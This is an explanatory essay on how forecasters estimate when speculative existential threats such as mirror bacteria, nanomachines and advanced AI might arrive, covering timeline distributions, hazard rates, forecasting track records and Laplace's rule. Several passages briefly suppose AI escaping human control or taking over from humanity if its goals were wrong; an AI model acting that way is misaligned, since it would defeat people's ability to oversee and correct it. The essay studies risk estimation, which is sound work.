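# Reasoning about the timescale of an existential threat that cannot yet be forecast

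## What makes an existential threat speculative, and what is meant by its timescale?

An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Some, like a collision with a large asteroid, existed before humans did. Others depend on technologies that nobody has built, or that exist only in weaker forms than the ones people fear. Examples include AI that escapes human control, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, self-replicating nanomachines and, before 1945, the atomic bomb. Nobody can say with confidence whether the danger from these technologies is years away, decades away or impossible, but philosophers, forecasters and risk analysts have developed ways to estimate the timing, and to plan for what they can't estimate.

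In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover, but not a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. The 2022 law in which the US Congress ordered a federal assessment of global catastrophes is narrower and counts only extinction as existential. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the study that the RAND Corporation produced in response, notes that researchers define even extinction differently, with some requiring zero survivors and others fewer than 5,000. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes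 a further dispute over whether to judge an event by what it turns out to destroy or by how much expected value humanity loses when it happens. The definition affects estimates of risk, so nuclear war looks worse if permanent collapse counts than if only extinction does. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the possible causes, considers extinction an unlikely direct result of nuclear war.

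### From demonstrated to speculative

A threat is speculative if its cause does not yet exist, or if nobody has observed that cause doing the feared harm. It is demonstrated if the cause exists and people have observed its harm at some scale. Most real cases fall somewhere between the two.

The threat from large asteroids is close to the demonstrated end. The geological record and telescope surveys supply a base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases). Willis and colleagues estimate that a body about three kilometres across, which could devastate the whole planet, hits Earth about once every ten million years. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than one kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a resulting chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one of that size hits this century. Vast numbers of smaller asteroids remain unknown, according to the Global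 Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025).

Nuclear war is a little more speculative. The weapons exist and have destroyed two cities, but the claim that a nuclear war could end humanity is an extrapolation from those explosions and from climate models.

Mirror-image bacteria are among the more speculative threats, because nobody has made one and the concern that they would evade immune systems is based on experiments with individual mirror-image molecules.

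Uncontrolled AI is harder to classify, because AI systems are in daily use but the event people fear, a permanent loss of human control, has not happened. In 2024, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to make up for the lack of evidence.

ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguishes rare events from unprecedented ones. No modern human has lived through a supervolcanic eruption, but geological evidence shows that such eruptions happen. Estimates of how often eruptions the size of Toba, 74,000 years ago, occur range from once in 60,000 years to once in six million. That range is very wide, but these eruptions have at least left a physical record. An unprecedented development has no such record, so researchers mostly have to rely on expert judgement.

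A demonstrated cause does not guarantee a usable probability either. The estimates that Willis and colleagues collected for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

### Risks without rigorous probabilities

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) argues that most of this century's existential risk may lie in "rather speculative scenarios to which we cannot assign precise probabilities", instead of in the best-documented threats. Humanity has survived asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to cause human extinction in the next hundred. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that puts the annual chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. No such record exists for technologies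 that are new or still to come. Bostrom adds that difficulty in quantifying a risk "does not imply that the risk is negligible".

Published estimates support Bostrom's view only weakly. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and attributed the largest part of it, one in ten, to AI with goals unlike ours. Specialists surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, again mostly from emerging or future technology. These figures are subjective. ÓhÉigeartaigh sees an element of guesswork in Ord's, and Bostrom was one of the two people who ran the survey. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's numbers for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

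Bostrom has a better argument, which is that the analysis itself may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such analyses has a fatal flaw. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when the analysis is flawed, the overall chance is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. These numbers are invented to illustrate Bostrom's argument. A similar problem affected the debate over the RHIC particle collider in the United States, where published probabilities of catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million.

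The argument from error shows that a risk is not necessarily negligible just because nobody can calculate it. But it does not provide an estimate of the risk, which may still turn out to be tiny.

### Whether, when and how bad

People who call a speculative threat "far off" or "unlikely" often conflate three uncertainties: whether the capability will ever arrive, when it will arrive, and how likely catastrophe is once it does. A person can be fairly sure about one and ignorant of the others.

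Mirror-image bacteria are an example of this. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Evolution cannot flip them all at once, so a bacterium with both reversed could only come from a laboratory. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes a plausible route. Once somebody can assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic DNA, proteins and lipids, and chemists can make the mirror version of each part, the same method should yield a mirror bacterium.

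The same group is much vaguer about the date. Their paper gives "at least a decade". Two of its authors, writing for Think Global Health, gave 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. In that article, the biologist Jack Szostak, another author of the 2024 paper, comments, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" More recently, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* described progress in synthetic biology and AI as bringing the capability closer.

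Adamala and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them began as sceptics. Szostak can thus consistently believe in the route, decline to name a year and remain unsure how bad the result would be. Whether mirror life is ever created is also partly a matter of choice, since the two writers in Think Global Health know of no scientist who still has it as a goal.

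The pieces combine by multiplication:

*chance of catastrophe by a given year = chance of arrival by that year × chance of catastrophe by that year, given arrival*

Suppose a survey asks how likely a new technology is to cause a catastrophe by 2060, and two people both answer 2%. The first thinks the technology has a 40% chance of arriving by then and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The second puts those chances at 4% and 50%. They give the same answer but disagree about how likely the technology is to arrive by 2060 and how dangerous it would be. If it appeared tomorrow, the first person's estimate would rise to about 5% and the second's to about 50%.

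Any statement about timing also needs to define the event. From here on, "arrival date" means the time when the feared capability or event first becomes possible in practice, which can be blurry. Toby Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* compares advanced AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see from the valley that their path runs through the cloud, but once they are in thin mist they cannot agree on whether they have entered it. Researchers already disagree about whether current systems count as "artificial general intelligence", a common label for AI with broadly human abilities, so two forecasts of its arrival may concern different events. Ord suggests instead estimating when AI could cross the threshold that matters for planning, the point at which it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong.

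### Reading a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution assigns probabilities to possible arrival dates, including "never". The one below is an invented example for a technology that nobody has built yet.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival in each year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1%, rising to 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 6% | 21% |
| 7 to 10 | 5%, falling to 3% | 36% |
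| 11 to 20 | 2% | 56% |
| 21 to 40 | 1% | 76% |
| 41 to 60 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 61 to 80 | 0.2% | 90% |
| Later, or never | | the remaining 10% |

The mode is the most likely single year, here year 6. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, here the end of year 17. The 80% interval runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, here from year 4 to year 80. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that it has a long tail towards later dates. This skew is natural because arrival cannot come earlier than today, but nothing limits how late it can be. Ord finds the same shape in several published AI forecasts.

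A forecaster who believed every number in the table and had to name one year might well say "six years", because no other year is more likely. But the technology has only a 6% chance of arriving in year 6, and a 21% chance of arriving by the end of it. About four times in five, year 6 will end without the technology and the forecast will look wrong, even though the forecaster expected this. Ord observes that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

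Something odder follows. Suppose six years do pass and the technology has not come. The forecaster crosses out the first 21% and spreads certainty over the 79% that is left, in the old proportions. The new median falls in year 25. At the start the median wait was 17 years; now it is another 19. To an outsider this looks like a prophet moving the date, but it is what consistent reasoning from the original table requires. (News during the six years could of course justify a larger change, in either direction.)

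The median is a better summary than the mode, but it still hides most of what the forecaster believes. A median of "seventeen years" sounds like advice to prepare for years 15 to 20, which hold just 12% of the probability. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears such a distribution explained in full and concludes that the expert has no idea when the event will happen. He thinks this conclusion understates the information in the distribution but is less misleading than a single year would be. He prefers to summarize the distribution with its 80% interval, provided the listener remembers that the event has a one-in-five chance of falling outside it.

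All this assumes that someone can justify the probabilities. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on, or justify, the probabilities that matter to a decision. Willis and colleagues describe the likelihood of AI catastrophe this way, and they chose not to focus their assessment on probabilities. Ord also calls the timing of AI deeply uncertain, but he still gives a probability distribution for it.

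### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The middle column of the table instead gives each year's chance as seen from today, which is 1% for year 30. There is a 65% chance that the event happens before year 30, so if it has not happened by then, the hazard rate for that year is 1% divided by the remaining 35%, or nearly 3%.

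Small hazards accumulate over time. If an event has a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it is 99% in any one year and 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, over thirty years. That leaves a 26% chance that it happens within thirty years, and over a century the chance reaches 63%. Adding up thirty separate 1% chances would give 30%, which is too high because the later years count only if the event hasn't already happened. The British government's 2006 Stern Review on climate economics assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, which Bostrom converts to about 9.5% over a hundred years.

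A constant hazard is also the simplest example of a misleading mode. At 1% a year, the most likely single year for the event is always the next one, because the event can happen in a later year only if it has not happened already, but the median is 69 years away.

Few hazards are constant. The chance that somebody builds a new technology may stay near zero while key parts are missing, then climb steeply once they are in place. The hazard of nuclear war can shift within weeks, because it depends on what a few leaders decide.

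"Timescale" means different things for well-understood and speculative threats. A large asteroid could hit in any year, and its timescale is how often such impacts happen. For a speculative threat, the timescale includes the wait for the threat to arrive and possibly a second wait for the harm. If a dangerous capability arrived in year 17 and carried a 1% chance of catastrophe every year afterwards, the chance of catastrophe over the next 30 years, by year 47, would be about 26%. Other capabilities might cause the most harm immediately, or never cause any.

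Planning for such a threat also depends on two other spans of time. Lead time is how long useful preparation takes before it gives protection, and warning time is how long before arrival the threat becomes plain enough to prompt action. If the lead time is longer, anyone who waits for a clear date will start preparing too late. Ord expects this with AI. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us and only the crudest responses remain. More generally, Bostrom argues that people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no second try. The practical question is therefore what to do, and how much to spend on it, before anyone can know the date.

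## How well can the arrival of a new technology be predicted decades ahead?

Some philosophers think that nobody can predict a new technology, because doing so would require knowledge that does not exist yet. If they are right, a timeline distribution for a speculative threat is only a guess written as numbers. Researchers have also studied the question by counting how many old forecasts came true.

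### The argument from principle

Karl Popper made the best-known version of the philosophical argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws people can discover. He wrote that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods. Anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. So nobody can predict history where it depends on new knowledge. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of a Stone Age prophet who foretells the wheel. The prophet has to describe a wheel to explain the prophecy, and describing it amounts to inventing it.

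In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch built on Popper by distinguishing prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, as the date of an eclipse follows from the theory of gravity. Prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Deutsch criticizes, for example, the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilization a 50% chance of surviving this century. A Russian roulette player knows the possible outcomes and their chances from how the revolver works, but the future of civilization depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Deutsch concludes that people cannot even list the possible outcomes for civilization, let alone give them probabilities.

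Popper's argument seems right, but it applies to predicting the content of a discovery. To predict when a technology will arrive, a forecaster only has to describe what it does. In 1900 many people could describe a powered aeroplane without knowing how to build one, and biologists today can describe a mirror-image bacterium and most of the steps towards making it. Popper's argument therefore allows a forecast of, say, a 30% chance that somebody will make one by 2050. Popper himself accepted forecasts of what would happen under given conditions.

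Deutsch's objection does apply to that statement, since he would ask what explains the 30%. One answer is that a probability can be useful without an explanation when the forecaster has a good record. If someone gives each of a hundred unrelated inventions a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, and about ten do, the forecasts were informative even though the forecaster didn't foresee how any of the ten would work. Deutsch could reply that the next discovery may be unlike the earlier ones. This is a serious worry about one-off events, but it also undermines the claim that a technology is safely far away. A government that puts off preparing for thirty years is assuming that the technology is unlikely to arrive sooner, even if nobody has stated a probability.

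The argument from principle is much stronger for technologies that nobody has imagined, since a forecaster has to think of a technology before estimating when it will arrive. The argument also applies to defences, so an estimate of the harm from a future technology has to allow for countermeasures that nobody has invented yet.

A less absolute version of Deutsch's position is possible. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind", progress through plenty of work and money, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Video games involve a lot of creative work, but their publishers' release dates are usually not absurdly wrong. Insight is harder to predict. The paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was proposed in 1859 and still unproved in 2012. Mathematicians seldom tried to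 say when someone would prove it. With AI, forecasters did not even know which insights were missing, or whether any were. If this distinction is right, forecasts should be most accurate when a steady trend leads to the result and least accurate when the result depends on a new idea.

### Sixty years of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers had collected. In 95 of them, the predictor gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance.

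Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could not score them as right or wrong. Instead, they checked how well the predictors agreed and whether the newer predictions resembled the failed ones. The predictors often disagreed by fifty years. Just over a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions they could test, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

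The paper's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. The research group AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and several other people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown. In it, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 47% of those by futurists. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who choose to work on a technology expect it sooner.

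People who publish predictions may also be unrepresentative of their field. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most seem to have expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted that survey as a single prediction. The public record from the period therefore makes computer scientists look more optimistic about how soon human-level AI would arrive than most of them were.

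Predicting human-level AI in "twenty years" is convenient, because it makes the work sound relevant and the predictor may have retired before anyone can check. But honest forecasters can also keep repeating that prediction, since the median in the previous section's invented timeline receded in the same way. If the median wait really was 20 years throughout, however, the chance of going 60 years without human-level AI was one half cubed, or one in eight. By 2012 that was mild evidence that the early forecasters had expected AI too soon, but it was not enough to show that the next twenty-year forecast would fail as well.

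### Old lists of future inventions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate how well each forecast had turned out on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating in the top two grades, which he counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were rated highest. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest rated.

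It is hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same list. It looks poor beside what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers several readings of this remark and settles on the obvious one, that they thought more than nine in ten would come true. On that reading, they were far too confident.

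A later study gave a much better result. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if anyone in the developed world had a complete system that had passed its tests, or was selling or using one, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

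Both studies found that forecasts were more accurate for computing and communications than for other kinds of technology. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for sensors, computing and communications, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's judges passed about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications, and less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed this to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. That fits the idea that forecasters can see where a trend is going but struggle when progress depends on something new.

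The high military score needs careful interpretation. Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of more than ten years. The two studies defined success differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time, so a forecast of 20 years had to come true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology had appeared by 2020, so they counted one that arrived in 2003 as a success. The lower figure is more relevant for predicting an arrival date.

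Even that figure depends on how the forecasts are scored. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up with a similar method and reported odd results in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that would make up a network of deep-space stations in 1985, but the scorers marked it wrong because the network had already looked like that in 1972. Open Philanthropy generally found it hard to learn much from old forecasts, because forecasters used vague wording, seldom stated how confident they were, and usually had little reason to care about being right.

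Kott and Perconti point out another gap, which matters more for threats. They scored the technologies that people had predicted, but did not try to count those that arrived unpredicted. A forecaster could do very well on their test and still miss the most dangerous weapon of the period.

### Probabilities checked after 25 years

In the best long-run test so far, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probabilities of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last of them came due in 2022. One set of questions was about whether particular countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and back it up with a test. The other, asked only in 1997, was about changes to national borders.

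The scoring method was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 and a non-event as 0. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Question and horizon | Always predicting no change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
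|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the forecasters became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but their 25-year forecasts still beat the assumption that nothing would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the others. On average, they gave a probability of 72% for countries that went on to test a weapon within 25 years and 9% for those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

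This is evidence against the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but it is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues readily acknowledge. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status. The forecasters had about a minute for each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give them a better chance. A more important limitation for speculative threats is that the bomb already existed. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, and its first test came in 2006. That was a good judgement about politics and a known technology, but it did not require guessing how long an undiscovered step would take.

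Tetlock and colleagues also asked about nuclear war. The proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years, and the non-specialists gave 18%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse. Because history runs only once, we can't tell from this result whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

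### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, mostly in fields such as AI, biology, climate and nuclear weapons. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

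The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed about the long run. The median estimates from experts in the relevant field were a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% from superforecasters. The gap was widest for AI, where experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. For extinction by nuclear war, the estimates were 0.55% and 0.074%. Both groups considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity, although nuclear weapons were a demonstrated threat and the AI in question did not exist.

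Months of argument and cash prizes changed few minds. The sample may explain part of the disagreement, since 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about AI. The forecasts may also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, people gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the format probably affected them less, but the tournament did not measure this.

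In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The largest surprise was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

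Each of the four results is some evidence that the experts understood AI better, favouring their probabilities by a factor of between two and four. If the questions were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models affected all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

The climate questions give another reason for caution, because both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts may have known something about AI, or they may have expected more progress from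 technology in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

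The participants who were most and least accurate on short-run questions had similar views on the risks to 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run estimates deserved trust, though the organisers had hoped it would.

### Underestimates of AI since 2025

Forecasts of AI progress have continued to miss. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as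 six to eighteen months would have worked well.

Mathematics was again the extreme case. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

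This complicates the distinction between grind and insight. AI companies reached a proof that had escaped mathematicians for decades largely by continuing to improve systems along trends that people could see in 2024, even though such a proof seems to require insight. Forecasters may be right that it is hard to predict when an insight will come, and still be unable to tell which goals require one.

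Todd's review is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, and many of them measure the same underlying progress. Test scores can rise much faster than a technology changes the world. Todd judges that he and most others were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

The blog Astral Codex Ten sets out two possible explanations for this run of errors. The first is that forecasters made a single mistake. Everybody misjudged the pace of AI between 2022 and 2026, all the questions depended on it, and forecasters should expect their errors to even out later. The second is that the usual method is wrong for this field. Good forecasters generally start from a base rate and adjust it a little, which works for elections but may do worse with AI than following one big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models. The record doesn't yet show which explanation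 is right, but the first gets harder to defend each time forecasters learn of their error and then repeat it. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of an AI solving a Millennium problem that year.

### The nanomachines that did not come

Self-replicating nanomachines are an example of a threat that people were not too slow to see coming, whereas a collection of recent AI forecasts would suggest that they always are. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build objects by placing atoms one at a time, and some of which could copy themselves. He calculated that if each copy took a thousand seconds to build, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours, and within two days the swarm would outweigh the Earth, given enough material. He warned that tough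 replicators could escape and consume living things, an idea that became famous as "grey goo".

In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for a halt to research on molecular nanotechnology. Specialists surveyed in 2008 estimated a 5% chance that weapons made with it would cause human extinction by 2100, the same chance they gave for superintelligent AI.

The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that enzymes already build molecules with great precision. The two never agreed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, since small factories would be simpler and more efficient. They thought nobody would make a runaway replicator by accident,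 and they worried more about deliberate misuse of the factories. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing might achieve.

Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself. This doesn't refute his warning, which was mostly about what would happen if the machines arrived, nor does it refute a probability of 5% by 2100. He later backed away from the accident scenario, but not from the technology. The episode does show that a plausible route to a technology is little help in predicting when it will arrive. Drexler had an argument that no law of physics ruled out assemblers, and living cells as proof that molecular machines can copy themselves. But he had no series of working prototypes, each better than the last, from which anyone could extrapolate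 a date. Forecasts about mirror bacteria have more to go on, because chemists have already made some of the mirror-image parts, but a plausible route through the remaining steps is still little guide to how long they will take.

### Which way the errors go

Technologies in this record arrived sometimes later and sometimes sooner than forecast. Forecasters expected hibernation, cheap green hydrogen and nanomachines too early. Many of the AI pioneers who made public predictions also expected success too early, while forecasters since 2022 have mostly expected it too late. Adding ten years to every AI forecast to correct for the premature ones would have made the recent errors larger.

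The difference between information technology and physical technology looks more systematic. Both large retrospective studies found it, and the tournament found a similar split between AI and climate equipment. Threats that need new hardware, factories or living organisms may therefore take longer than enthusiasts expect, even when the software improves quickly. But this tendency has been seen in only a few samples, and AI that speeds up laboratory work could weaken it.

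Forecasters have been overconfident in both directions. Kahn and Wiener gave high probabilities to things that did not happen, and the superforecasters of 2022 gave very low probabilities to things that did. If, as Fye and colleagues found, only about one in seven long-range forecasts comes true within 30% of the predicted waiting time, a forecaster who says "20 years" needs an 80% interval far wider than 14 to 26 years. The interval should extend closer to the present as well as further into the future.

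Accuracy over a few years can be some evidence of accuracy over decades. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the proliferation specialists were ahead on five-year forecasts and still ahead on 25-year ones, but they were answering the same question about the same countries each time. A participant in the 2022 tournament who correctly expected an AI to win a mathematics medal had shown some skill at judging the pace of AI. That skill is relevant to when a dangerous system might arrive, but hardly at all to how likely such a system is to cause a catastrophe. Any estimate for 2100 depends on both, and no forecaster has a track record on the second. The next tournament questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

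## How can a date be estimated for something that has never happened?

When a technology has no past arrivals to count, a forecaster can estimate its date by counting the years that have passed without it, extending a trend that leads towards it, asking specialists, or modelling the steps that remain. Forecasters have applied all four methods to AI, and in November 2026 their median dates for the decisive advances still ranged from 2027 to 2040.

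### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. His answer also works for an event that has not happened in any year so far, if we assume that the event has the same unknown chance of happening each year and that, before the first year, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely.

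If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p) to the power of n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the average for n + m years by the average for n years gives the rule:

*chance of no arrival in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)*

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing a system that matches people at virtually every mental task. Laplace's rule of succession, counting each year as one trial, gives a 71/91, or 78%, chance of another 20 years without one, and so a 22% chance of arrival by 2046. The median wait is another 71 years, since under this rule it is always about as long as the wait so far.

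The only fact about AI that this calculation uses is how long people have been trying to build it. That is convenient for someone who knows nothing else, but it gives strange results. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. It also favours newer ideas. People have gone 40 years without building Drexler's nanomachines, so the rule gives a 33% chance that they will be built in the next 20. That is higher than its estimate for AI only because people have been failing to build nanomachines for less time.

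### Why the prior decides the answer

The trouble comes from the prior, meaning the probabilities a person starts with before looking at the record. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in X, the formula becomes:

*chance of no arrival in the next m years = (n + X − 1) / (n + m + X − 1)*

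Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For larger values, X is roughly the number of years within which the forecaster originally thought success was as likely as not. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance that no AI of this kind arrives in the next 20 years is 369/389, so the chance that one does is about 5%.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance of success within 20 years, at the start | Chance of success within the next 20 years, after 70 years of failure |
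|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly lower the estimate of a forecaster who expected success at once, but they barely change the estimates in the lower rows, which assume a wait of centuries. Davidson concluded that a very low estimate for AI could not come from the failures so far. It had to come from a belief, held before the research began, that the job would take hundreds or thousands of years.

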